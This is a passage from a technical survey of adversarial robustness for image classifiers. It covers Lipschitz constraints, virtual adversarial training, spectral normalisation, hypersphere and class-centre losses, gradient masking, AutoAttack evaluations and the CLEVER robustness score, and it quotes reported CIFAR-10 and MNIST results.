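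For a given two-class boundary, the best 1-Lipschitz score is the signed distance to the boundary, because the guaranteed radius then equals the true distance. In the linear example, w/5 gives this score. Dividing a deep network by its global constant usually gives a worse score, because the rescaled network's slope is below 1 in many places.

The rescaling argument works because a classifier's label depends only on the order of its logits. A regression output has fixed units, so rescaling it changes the prediction. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, therefore rescales the outputs in the classification loss but not in the loss for box positions.

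A Lipschitz limit matters because, with L fixed, a network cannot lower its training loss simply by scaling up its logits, so any larger margin also brings a larger guaranteed radius. VAT instead reduces the slope, while hypersphere embedding limits the size of the margin and relies on adversarial training to reduce the slope.

Chiron and colleagues' experiments show that training under a limit differs from rescaling afterwards. Among networks trained with different fixed values of L, confidence matched accuracy best at about L = 32. But for a network already trained with L = 1, the best correction was to multiply its logits by only 1.85. They attribute most of the gap to the 1-Lipschitz network being much less accurate, which justified less confidence. Their method therefore adjusts L during training. After each pass through the data, it divides L by the temperature that would best correct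 the network's confidence, until that temperature is 1. Four different starting values led to the same final L.

### When one constraint implies another

A limit on the logits also limits VAT's penalty. Suppose the map from input to logits has Lipschitz constant L. A perturbation of length ε then changes the vector of logits by at most Lε. The second derivative of the KL divergence along a unit vector of logit changes is the variance of that vector's entries, weighted by the class probabilities, as in VAT's curvature. Two entries of a unit vector can differ by at most √2, so this variance is at most (√2)²/4 = ½. It follows that

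KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r)) ≤ L²ε²/4

for a perturbation of any length, and that VAT's curvature is at most L²/2. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a change of length 36/255 can produce a KL divergence of at most 0.005.

Low curvature does not guarantee a low Lipschitz constant when softmax saturates. The classifier with weights 10w has almost no curvature at x but a Lipschitz constant of 50. Curvature limits the slope only if something also limits confidence. In the two-class case, the slope is √(λ₁/(p(1 − p))), where λ₁ is VAT's curvature. If confidence never exceeded 90%, a curvature of 0.166 would imply a slope of at most 1.36. At the original classifier's confidence of 99.3%, the same curvature corresponds to a slope of 5.

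A large Jacobian of the logits can also be harmless. Adding 1,000x₁ to every logit of a ten-class network raises its Lipschitz constant to roughly 3,000 but doesn't change the probabilities or the decision boundary. VAT's penalty correctly stays the same, while the Lipschitz constant overstates how sensitive the predictions are. Terjék's derivation of VAT as a special case of Lipschitz regularisation is consistent with both cases, because the function it constrains maps images to probabilities instead of logits.

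Stable probabilities do not imply compact features either. Nguyen, Gamboa and colleagues point out in *Training More Robust Classification Model via Discriminative Loss and Gaussian Noise Injection* (2024) that two features far apart can produce identical probabilities, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax output unchanged. The last layer also discards information, since with 512-dimensional features and ten classes, at least 502 independent directions in feature space have no effect on the logits.

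In the other direction, features that barely move under attack give stable predictions if the last layer has a small spectral norm, because moving the feature vector by η moves the logits by at most σ(W)·η. Placing features of the same class close together is not enough. Nguyen and colleagues prove that a penalty that encourages compactness within classes can have trivial solutions if nothing separates the classes, such as a network that maps every image to one point, and that a penalty that encourages only separation can too. They also prove that keeping features stable under Gaussian noise lowers the curvature of the loss with respect to the input, and that lower curvature makes features more stable under such noise. This links compactness to the smoothness penalties, but for random noise and not for a perturbation that an attacker chooses.

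### Global and local penalties on the same networks

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, compared a penalty on the weights with a penalty near the data. The first was Yoshida and Miyato's penalty on each layer's spectral norm. The second penalised the largest singular value of the whole network's Jacobian J at each training image:

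(λ/2) · σ(J(x))²

In practice, the researchers used power iteration to find the most sensitive input direction v, then penalised the squared change in the logits between x and x + εv. This method closely resembles Terjék's version of VAT for logits and takes as much computation as adversarial training with PGD.

The experiments used a seven-layer convolutional network and a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-10, with the strength of each penalty chosen so that accuracy on unmodified images matched that of adversarial training. Under ten steps of PGD, the networks with the local penalty were as robust as the adversarially trained ones, but the global penalty gave little robustness. The singular values of the networks' Jacobians, measured at 200 test images with and without an attack, may explain this. Adversarial training and the local penalty greatly reduced these values, while the global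 penalty barely changed them. Running ten rounds of power iteration per update for the global penalty, instead of one, made no difference.

Roth and colleagues attribute the result to where each penalty acts. An ideal robust classifier is almost constant around the images of each class and changes sharply between classes. A global bound has to cover the sharpest transition, even if no images lie there. To test this explanation, they measured how many ReLU units kept the same on/off state when they added noise to an input. The local penalty and adversarial training made these states more stable around test images, but had no effect around random points far from any image.

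They also proved that adversarial training can be exactly equivalent to a local penalty of this kind. The equivalence requires an attack that maximises the distance between clean and attacked logits, a perturbation budget small enough that no ReLU unit switches on or off, and an infinitely large step size before each projection. With ordinary budgets the equivalence is approximate, because both methods make the network nearly linear around the data. Adversarial training is therefore more like VAT than spectral normalisation.

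The experiment is weaker evidence against global constraints in general, because the convolutional networks used batch normalisation, which can partly undo a limit on the weights, and the spectral penalty was soft. A 1-Lipschitz network has neither weakness.

The ranking also depends on the aim. Yoshida and Miyato compared their spectral penalty with single-step adversarial training, but measured accuracy only on unmodified test images. Training with the spectral penalty gave higher accuracy in all eight combinations of network, dataset and batch size, by 1.5 to 4.8 percentage points.

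Terjék compared spectral normalisation with a VAT-style penalty on an artificial regression problem. A small ReLU network had to learn a function of two inputs that is 0 on a ring and 1 elsewhere, while keeping its slope at most 1. Spectral normalisation made the function too smooth, with a steepest slope far below 1. The penalty came closer to the best 1-Lipschitz solution but needed more tuning and computation. When the network included batch normalisation, spectral normalisation was only slightly better than no constraint, whereas the penalty still produced a fairly smooth function. Terjék presents the example to illustrate how the methods differ, not to rank them.

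### Class-weight normalisation in a 1-Lipschitz network

The constraints can also be combined, as Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) did in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* by adding class-weight normalisation to certified networks. Earlier 1-Lipschitz networks required the class vectors in the last layer to have length 1 and to be at right angles to each other, so turning one vector to improve its class's logit forces the others to turn too. They argue that learning one class in this way makes the network lose information about the others, particularly when there are many classes.

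They kept the unit lengths and dropped the right angles. The layers before the last are still 1-Lipschitz, so a change to the image moves the feature vector by no more than the change's own length. The gap between the logits of the predicted class y and a rival j can then change by at most ‖W_y − W_j‖ times that length. This guarantees a radius of

the smallest value of (f_y − f_j) / ‖W_y − W_j‖ over all rivals j

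where f_y and f_j are the logits. With class vectors at right angles, the denominator is √2 and the formula gives the usual margin/√2. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the denominator is only 0.894, so a logit gap of 0.2 guarantees a radius of 0.224 instead of 0.141. For opposite vectors the denominator is 2, and the radius is 0.1.

Singla and colleagues first left the class vectors unconstrained. The vectors often became long, which made the guaranteed radii smaller. This fits the rescaling argument, since longer vectors can lower the loss without enlarging the radii.

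On CIFAR-100, normalising the class vectors of a 15-layer network raised accuracy from 42.9% to 47.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 28.8% to 33.5%. Certified accuracy improved at all eight depths tested, by 1.7 to 4.7 points, with the smallest gain in the deepest network. CIFAR-10 showed no significant gain; there, each class vector had to be at right angles to only nine others instead of 99. The method does not normalise the features. Normalising them could amplify changes to short feature vectors and so break the guarantee.

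### Combinations with adversarial training

Several studies add one or more of these constraints to adversarial training. Farnia and colleagues found that adding spectral normalisation to single-step adversarial training raised AlexNet's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 9 percentage points. The gain was 4 points for a variant that limits how far the attacker can shift the dataset as a whole.

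Pang and colleagues combined hypersphere embedding with TRADES, which already contains a KL smoothness penalty. On CIFAR-10, adding the embedding raised accuracy under 20 steps of PGD from 56.5% to 62.0%, so it improved robustness to that attack beyond what the KL penalty achieved. Under FAB, an attack that searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, accuracy was 53.6% without hypersphere embedding and 53.5% with it.

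Bui, Le and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness*, added several terms at once. They started from the observation that an image and its adversarial version, although almost identical as pixels, move further apart in the later layers of a network. Their method splits the network at an intermediate layer and adds three components to the usual loss on clean and attacked images:

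- **Local compactness** penalises the distance between the features of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- **Global compactness** penalises the distance between features of the same class, with weight 1, and rewards distance between features of different classes, with weight 0.01.
- **The clustering terms** favour confident predictions and penalise the KL divergence between the predictions on the clean and attacked images. The aim is to keep the decision boundary out of dense groups of features.

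Bui and colleagues credit the KL term to VAT, but they compute it on the examples that adversarial training or TRADES already generated, without VAT's power iteration. Their compactness terms measure distances and do not put features on a sphere. Local compactness is a smoothness penalty, since dividing the feature distance by the length of the perturbation gives the average slope in the attacked direction. Global compactness, like the class-centre losses, hardly constrains the slope around any one image.

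On MNIST, the components were added one at a time and tested against 40 steps of PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.325, slightly above the 0.3 used in training. Adversarial training alone gave 88.1% accuracy. Local compactness raised this to 91.4%, global compactness to 94.5% and the clustering terms to 95.0%. Accuracy on unmodified images stayed between 99.3% and 99.4%. The small final gain does not show that the KL term is weak, because that term was tested only after the other components had removed more than half of the errors.

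The CIFAR-10 results below use all the components that the researchers switched on for each network. The attacks use 20 steps of PGD, with perturbations of at most 0.031. The last column shows accuracy when the attacker tries every wrong class in turn. All figures are percentages.

| Network | Training | No attack | PGD | PGD on every class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 67.9 | 33.1 | 18.7 |
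| Small convolutional | Adversarial, added terms | 69.1 | 37.7 | 22.6 |
| Small convolutional | TRADES | 71.4 | 35.8 | 18.0 |
| Small convolutional | TRADES, added terms | 69.0 | 39.7 | 26.7 |
| ResNet | Adversarial | 78.8 | 44.1 | 41.2 |
| ResNet | Adversarial, added terms | 78.4 | 44.7 | 41.4 |
| ResNet | TRADES | 83.3 | 37.5 | 35.1 |
| ResNet | TRADES, added terms | 82.0 | 40.2 | 37.7 |

The added terms raised the small network's accuracy under attack by about 4 to 9 points but hardly helped the adversarially trained ResNet, so the gain depends heavily on the network and the underlying training method. *Supplementary to "Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness"* reports that under 100 steps of PGD, the small network was 36.9% accurate with the terms and 32.9% without them. Moving the compactness terms to other layers of that network changed its accuracy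 under PGD by less than a point.

The same document lists the confidence term as switched off for MNIST and the ResNet, but the main paper describes the MNIST test as using both clustering terms, so it is unclear whether the KL term alone produced the last half-point on MNIST.

The compactness terms also depend on scale, because the first part of the network can shrink all its features if the second part enlarges them again. Limiting the spectral norms of the later layers would prevent this, but Bui and colleagues did not do so. Neither they nor the other researchers who combined constraints compared VAT, spectral normalisation and hypersphere embedding on the same network, so their results show that some of the constraints can add to each other, but not which contributes most.

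## Whether the reported robustness survives stronger attacks

Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on a network's true robustness, because a stronger attack might lower it. A stronger attack cannot invalidate a correct certificate, but most of the robustness figures for virtual adversarial training, spectral normalisation and hypersphere methods come from attacks. Under later, stronger attacks, smoothness penalties that use a strong search in training have lost up to about three percentage points, while several sphere and class-centre methods have lost most or all of their reported robustness.

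### Gradient masking and its warning signs

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, meaning that their design left attacks without useful gradients. The paper's attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the budgets the defences claimed to withstand.

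The gradients failed for different reasons. Some defences included a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding the pixel values. Against these, the attack used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real network forwards but treats the rounding as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. Other defences made random changes at prediction time, so the attack averaged the gradient over many random draws. A third group passed the input through so many stages that the gradient vanished or exploded, and the attack used a change of variables to avoid those stages.

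Athalye and colleagues list five signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which has no access to the network's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box attack, which does.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
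- A much larger budget barely increases the attack's success.

None of these signs should appear when an attack works. For example, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into uniform grey, so no classifier should do better than guessing. Standard adversarial training showed none of the signs, and it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

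A defence can avoid all five signs and still be weak. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) therefore ask designers to test adaptive attacks, those designed with knowledge of the particular defence. Existing attacks with default settings are not enough, because researchers tuned them against earlier defences. The attacker should know everything about the defence except secrets that are easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers. An attack must also respect the budget and norm the defence claims to withstand. For instance, an ℓ∞ attack on a network certified only in ℓ2 gives useful information but does not break the defence.

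Gradient masking can also be partial, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) looks for a way to measure its extent without designing a new attack for every network.

### How the scale of the logits misleads an attack

Most PGD attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss. If z_k is the logit of class k, p_k its probability and y the correct class, the gradient they follow is

Σ p_k · ∇(z_k − z_y), summed over the wrong classes k

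Each wrong class therefore pulls the attack towards itself with a strength equal to its current probability.

When the gaps between logits are very large, all the wrong classes have probabilities close to zero and the gradient vanishes. This is why the linear classifier with its weights multiplied by ten had almost no loss gradient, although its decision boundary had not moved. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found the same effect in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, so 100 steps of PGD had little effect. Dividing the logits by a constant changed none of the network's predictions but made the same attack far more effective. The network's accuracy was 81.3% on unmodified images, 79.7% under a cross-entropy attack without this rescaling, and 40.2% under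 the full AutoAttack.

Very small logits cause a different problem. Suppose a network with ten classes uses cosines as its logits, which confines them to the range from −1 to 1. The correct class has a cosine of 0.6, its strongest rival 0.5 and the other eight classes −0.1. Softmax gives the rival only 19% of the probability assigned to the wrong classes, so much of the attack is directed at the other eight, which are unlikely to overtake the correct class. If the attacker first multiplies the cosines by 15, the rival's share rises to 99.9%.

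Croce and Hein designed a loss that does not depend on scale. For a correctly classified image, the attack tries to lower the ratio

(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in order. For logits of 5, 4 and 1 the ratio is 0.25, and it stays at 0.25 if all three are 100 times larger. AutoAttack includes a version of this loss that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn. It also includes a cross-entropy attack, and both use a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls. The remaining two attacks are FAB and the random search, called Square Attack.

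Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks that make no random choices at prediction time. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the original papers had reported, and for 13 it was more than 10 percentage points lower.

### Compact convolution and L2-softmax

Ranjan and colleagues' results show several of the warning signs. They compared an ordinary network with one using L2-softmax, which normalises only the final features, and one using compact convolution, which normalises every patch in every layer. None of the networks in the table was adversarially trained. All figures are percentages except the distances in the second-last row. DeepFool's budget is a share of the image's ℓ2 length.

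| CIFAR-10 test | Ordinary | L2-softmax | Compact convolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 91.14 | 91.37 | 90.54 |
| Accuracy, FGSM at 2/255 | 60.82 | 70.58 | 73.72 |
| Accuracy, FGSM at 8/255 | 14.30 | 63.71 | 69.65 |
| Accuracy, FGSM at 16/255 | 8.57 | 62.59 | 66.23 |
| Accuracy, DeepFool up to 10% | 5.73 | 66.63 | 73.17 |
| Accuracy, DeepFool up to 50% | 5.72 | 28.85 | 64.02 |
| Mean Carlini–Wagner distance | 0.277 | 0.717 | 0.352 |
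| Carlini–Wagner success rate | 100 | 94.26 | 99.95 |

At a budget of 8/255, compact convolution raised accuracy under FGSM from 14.30% to 69.65%. But its accuracy fell by only 7.5 points when the budget grew eightfold, from 2/255 to 16/255. DeepFool failed on most images even when it could change each one by half its norm.

The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded on almost every image, with an average change only 27% longer than for the ordinary network. An image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28, so a change of 0.352 is little more than 1% of its length. DeepFool therefore missed adversarial examples well inside its smallest budget. The Carlini–Wagner figures do not give the network's exact accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, since an ℓ2 attack can change a few pixels by more than that. Still, most of the apparent gain under FGSM and DeepFool seems to come from those attacks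 failing.

The MNIST results show the same pattern. Ranjan and colleagues attacked each network directly with FGSM, and also ran a black-box attack, using adversarial examples made against a substitute network trained to imitate the target's answers. The direct attack would be expected to do more damage, and at ε = 0.4 it did for the ordinary network, which had 19.39% accuracy under the direct attack and 32.84% under the black-box one. But compact convolution had 60.65% under the direct attack and 28.19% under the black-box one, and L2-softmax had 45.16% and 26.63%. Compact convolution's lead over the ordinary network is 41 points under the direct attack, but only 9 if we take the stronger attack for each network. At ε = 0.1 and 0.2, the direct attack was stronger for all three networks.

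Compact convolution showed little apparent robustness on ImageNet. At a budget of 1/255, FGSM left the ordinary network with 10.14% accuracy and compact convolution with 12.68%. Most of this difference reflects compact convolution's higher accuracy on unmodified images (68.00% against 60.52%).

L2-softmax has better evidence of robustness on CIFAR-10. Its mean Carlini–Wagner distance of 0.717 is 2.6 times that of the ordinary network, and a saturated softmax cannot explain the result because this attack works on the logits. However, the attack failed on almost 6% of the images. An attack with no size limit should always succeed, so this one was not fully effective against the network and may also have overestimated the distances. It targeted only the class with the second-highest score. On MNIST, where the attack succeeded on every image, L2-softmax increased the mean distance only from 1.393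 to 1.453.

Label smoothing, which trains a network towards a probability of 90% for the correct class instead of 100%, did better than compact convolution under the Carlini–Wagner attack on both datasets. The mean distances were 0.413 for label smoothing and 0.352 for compact convolution on CIFAR-10, and 1.626 and 1.449 on MNIST.

Adding adversarial training with FGSM did not settle whether compact convolution withstands stronger attacks. When Ranjan and colleagues trained it on FGSM examples at 8/255, its accuracy rose from 73.3% to 76.8% as the test budget grew from 2/255 to 8/255. A competent attacker cannot do worse with a larger budget. The ordinary network also scored higher at 8/255 than at 4/255 after this training, so the single-step training is a more likely cause of the rise than the normalisation.

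### Hypersphere embedding under adaptive attack

Hypersphere embedding starts from a stronger position because Pang and colleagues combined it with multi-step adversarial training, but how much the embedding adds is disputed. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 with and without the embedding. SPSA is a black-box attack that estimates a gradient from the network's outputs at random nearby points. The feature attack works on the network's internal features instead of its loss.

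| Attack | Adversarial training | With hypersphere embedding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500-step PGD, standard loss | 51.63 | 57.59 | +5.96 |
| 500-step PGD, adaptive loss | 51.63 | 52.54 | +0.91 |
| FAB | 51.23 | 54.45 | +3.22 |
| Feature attack | 52.38 | 52.88 | +0.50 |
| SPSA, 80 steps | 65.67 | 65.97 | +0.30 |

The standard attack uses cross-entropy on the network's predictions, which Pang and colleagues define as the softmax of the unscaled cosines. The adaptive attack instead uses the training loss, with its scale of 15 and its margin. The ordinary network has neither, so its figure stays the same. Changing the loss removed about five sixths of the gain, as we would expect from the example with ten cosines. As the paper describes the method, the attack used during training also lacks the scale, so the network may have learned to resist a poorly aimed attack and then been tested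 against the same kind.

Pang and colleagues included the adaptive attack to rule out obfuscated gradients, and they point out that their network still beat the baseline under it. The FAB result also supports them. With TRADES, the embedding added 3.0 points under the feature attack but brought no gain under FAB. With adversarial logit pairing, another form of adversarial training, the embedding lost 0.9 points under the feature attack. They also reported 53.16% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 53.74% for a deeper network, but no AutoAttack result for a baseline trained in the same way.

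Fakorede and colleagues later made that comparison using AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 51.80% without hypersphere embedding and 51.65% with it, while TRADES reached 53.06% and 52.11% respectively. The embedding also slightly lowered both methods' accuracy on CIFAR-100. The two papers' AutoAttack figures for adversarial training with the embedding, 53.16% and 51.65%, differ by 1.51 points, which is more than the 0.91-point gain under the adaptive attack. The embedding may therefore help or hurt slightly, but a gain of five or six points is not credible.

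Fakorede and colleagues' own method, which penalises angles directly, shows the same gap between attacks. It scored 63.28% under 500 steps of PGD, more than 8 points above ordinary TRADES, but 52.69% under AutoAttack, slightly below TRADES. On CIFAR-100 it kept a small lead over TRADES, at 25.32% against 24.65%.

Testing the two penalties separately shows how a weak attack can mislead a designer.

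| Penalties added to angular adversarial training | 500-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.34 | 50.97 |
| Angle to the correct class vector | 61.52 | 53.10 |
| Spacing between class vectors | 63.37 | 51.15 |
| Both | 63.28 | 52.69 |

The penalty that pulls adversarial features towards the correct class vector gained 2.1 points under AutoAttack, the stronger attack, but lost 0.8 under PGD. Anyone choosing between the penalties by PGD alone would have dropped it and kept the spacing penalty, which did almost nothing under AutoAttack.

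### Class centres

Class-centre methods have fared worst against stronger attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the original papers had included some adaptive attack, but it was often borrowed from work on a different defence.

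One of the thirteen was the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, which pulls each feature towards a fixed centre for its class. The network predicts the class with the nearest centre, and its logits are the negative distances to the centres. Pang and other colleagues had claimed robustness even under strong adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues judged that the paper contained no such analysis. They found that the largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200. Softmax turns a gap of 200 into a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the cross-entropy gradient is also zero.

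Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so saturation was not the whole problem. Tramèr and colleagues then stopped using softmax. For each wrong class i, their attack minimised

‖g(x) − μᵢ‖²

where g(x) is the feature vector and μᵢ is the centre of class i. With respect to the features, the gradient of this loss grows with the distance from the centre, so it does not fade when the target is far away. At a budget of 0.031, the attack left less than 0.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. It is essentially the defence's own training loss, aimed at the wrong centre.

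AutoAttack confirmed the result without being adjusted for this defence. The table compares Croce and Hein's results for class-centre methods with those for standard adversarial training, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. "Scale-free" is the attack that uses the ratio of logit gaps. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | No attack | Originally reported | Cross-entropy | Scale-free | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
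|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-Mahalanobis | 93.52 | 31.40 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Max-Mahalanobis, adversarial training | 80.89 | 55.00 | 57.07 | 43.50 | 49.73 | 43.48 |
| Prototype conformity | 89.16 | 32.32 | 8.16 | 1.13 | 33.91 | 0.28 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 53.10 | 44.04 |

Random search did far better than the cross-entropy attack against the Max-Mahalanobis network, a clear sign of masking. With adversarial training added, the network was robust, but slightly less so than with standard adversarial training alone, and its accuracy on unmodified images was 6 points lower. Tramèr and colleagues saw this in several defences combined with adversarial training. If the defence weakens the attack that generates the training examples, the network trains on weak examples and does not learn to resist stronger ones.

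Prototype conformity, which learns its class centres during training, failed in a less obvious way. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced the method, checked for gradient masking. Iterative attacks beat single-step ones, and white-box attacks beat black-box ones, as they should without masking. In AutoAttack, all three gradient attacks also did much better than random search, so the gradients were usable. The original tests had not exploited them well enough, and AutoAttack reduced the reported robust accuracy from 32.32% to 0.28%.

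Tramèr and colleagues also broke a related defence that trains several networks to produce a binary code and picks the class with the closest codeword. Its designers had reported nearly 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn any image plain grey. The designers cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, but Tramèr and colleagues saw evidence of masking because the curve never reached zero. They removed the sigmoid and logarithm steps that made the gradient unstable and attacked the underlying scores. This reduced accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to less than 5%.

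These failures show that these training losses gave no meaningful protection without adversarial training, even though they produced features that looked well separated on ordinary images. They do not prove that compact features are useless.

### Smoothness penalties and spectral normalisation

Methods derived from virtual adversarial training kept much more of their reported robustness. Croce and Hein tested several of them on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 for TRADES and 8/255 for the others. The figures are again percentages.

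| Method | No attack | Originally reported | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised adversarial training | 86.46 | 56.30 | 56.03 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
| Local linearity | 86.28 | 52.81 | 52.84 |
| CURE, wider network | 83.11 | 41.40 | 38.50 |
| CURE, smaller network | 80.41 | 36.30 | 33.70 |

The two most accurate original estimates came from papers that used compute-intensive attacks with many restarts or target classes. CURE reaches 38.5% by penalising curvature alone, without training on adversarial examples. That is lower than the 44.04% of standard adversarial training but far above what the class-centre losses achieved by themselves.

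None of these results covers VAT in its original form, and its short search makes masking a real possibility.

Spectral normalisation without adversarial training has been tested mainly against weaker attacks. Spectral normalisation, soft spectral penalties and Parseval training all protected networks less than adversarial training did, even under FGSM or PGD. None of those experiments used AutoAttack, so they may overstate robustness. A constraint that shrinks the logits can weaken a cross-entropy attack by spreading it over irrelevant classes, as unscaled cosines do.

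Strictly 1-Lipschitz networks have been tested with AutoAttack, and the outcome depends on the norm. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the large BRONet has 21.0% robust accuracy, less than half the 44.04% of standard adversarial training, but it was designed to certify robustness to small ℓ2 changes.

### The dispute over the CLEVER score

Attacks can fail to find adversarial examples that exist, but robustness can also be estimated without an attack. In 2018, Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues proposed CLEVER, a score that estimates a distance around an image within which no adversarial example exists. It divides the gap between the logits of the predicted class and a rival class by an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, which is the fastest rate at which that gap can change near the image. To estimate this constant, CLEVER computes gradients at many random points around the image, records the largest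 in each batch, and uses extreme value theory to predict the overall maximum.

In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) objected that CLEVER estimates a bound without guaranteeing it. His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an undefended network, which rounds each pixel value up to the next multiple of 1/255. Digital images usually have only 256 brightness levels, so the network works as before and remains easy to fool. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient at randomly sampled points is nearly always zero, and CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score.

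A staircase function has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not cover it. Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp, which gives the function a finite constant. If the ramps take up a millionth of each step, a random pixel value has a one-in-a-million chance of landing on one, yet the slope there is a million times the average. Sampling is even less likely to hit narrower ramps.

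He added that rounding inside a computer can accidentally have the same effect, for instance when a sigmoid saturates. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user with a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the measurement has failed.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that the CLEVER score uses logits, which avoids softmax saturation, and that sampling many points helps it escape small flat regions. They also regard CLEVER as a tool for designers, who know what their network contains. A designer whose network includes a staircase function can use BPDA to treat that function as the identity when computing gradients.

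Weng and colleagues tested this by adding two masking steps to a 121-layer network trained on ImageNet. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the network reduced colours to 3 bits per channel, and 0.115 when it compressed images as JPEGs. Neither step inflated the score, and the researchers concluded that their results resolved Goodfellow's concerns.

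The reply deals with gradient masking that the user knows about. Goodfellow had already accepted that such a user could correct for it, and the reply does not answer his objection about silent failures. A network that learns to mask its gradients during training has no separate layer for BPDA to replace. The scores were also lower than the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, as lower bounds should be, but this is a weak check because the true minimum distance may be shorter than the one the attack found.

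Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order score that combines the slope at the image with the greatest curvature nearby. Its formula has the same form as the one behind CURE. On a small CIFAR-10 network, with the least likely class as the target, the first-order and second-order scores averaged 0.057 and 0.051, while the attack needed 0.310. The second-order formula gives a valid guarantee if the curvature bound is correct, but sampling can underestimate curvature as well as slope. Certified methods avoid this by computing an upper bound from the weights.

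### The strongest empirical defences

In Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison, the most robust CIFAR-10 networks all used some form of adversarial training. The best reached 59.53% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 using additional unlabelled images, and unsupervised adversarial training came second with 56.03%. Several newer defences that claimed record robustness were weaker than standard adversarial training.

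Later progress came largely from bigger networks and synthetic training images. In 2023, Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack by combining the TRADES loss with images from a diffusion model. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up this approach in 2024 and reached about 74%. They predicted that accuracy would level off at around 90% with further scaling.

The leading methods of the mid-2020s therefore use TRADES's KL penalty, which descends from VAT, and do not depend on spectral normalisation or hypersphere embedding.

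Their AutoAttack scores are still only upper limits on their robust accuracy. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the specific defence. On MNIST, the most robust network in Croce and Hein's comparison, which was trained to produce certificates, kept 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its verified accuracy was 93.32%, so a stronger attack within that budget could lower its score by at most 0.64 percentage points.

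## What smoothness costs in accuracy

Classifiers trained for robustness usually make more mistakes on unmodified images. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) report that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 93.8% accuracy, while networks trained with adversarial training or TRADES reached between 83.5% and 85.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute the loss to current training methods. Other researchers have proved that smoothness restricts what some networks can represent, or that it greatly increases the number of parameters they need.

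### What bounded ReLU layers cannot represent

Suppose each input is a single number, with class A at 0 and 2 and class B at 1 and 3. A zigzag function with slopes −1, 1 and −1 can equal 0.5 at both class A points and −0.5 at both class B points. This function is 1-Lipschitz, and its guaranteed radius at each point, 0.5, is the true distance to the nearest decision boundary.

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) showed in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that a ReLU network cannot get this guarantee from the product of its layer norms. They use the ℓ∞ norm, for which a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In their proof, they follow a straight line through the input space and add up the size of every change in the output's slope, plus the size of the slope at each far end. For the input itself, this total is 0 + 1 + 1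 = 2. A linear layer multiplies the total by at most its norm, and ReLU never increases it, so if the product of the layer norms is k, the output's total is at most 2k.

The absolute value function has a total of 4, because its slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end. Its layer-by-layer bound must be at least 2, although its true Lipschitz constant is 1. The zigzag has a total of 6, so its bound must be at least 3. If the layer norms multiply to 1, the network can score at most 1/6 at the four points, which guarantees only a third of the true distance. Each further turn widens the gap.

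Huster and colleagues also penalised the product of layer norms in MNIST networks. A stronger penalty lowered accuracy and enlarged the guaranteed radii only up to a point. The guarantees were about as weak on training images as on new ones, so the networks were underfitting.

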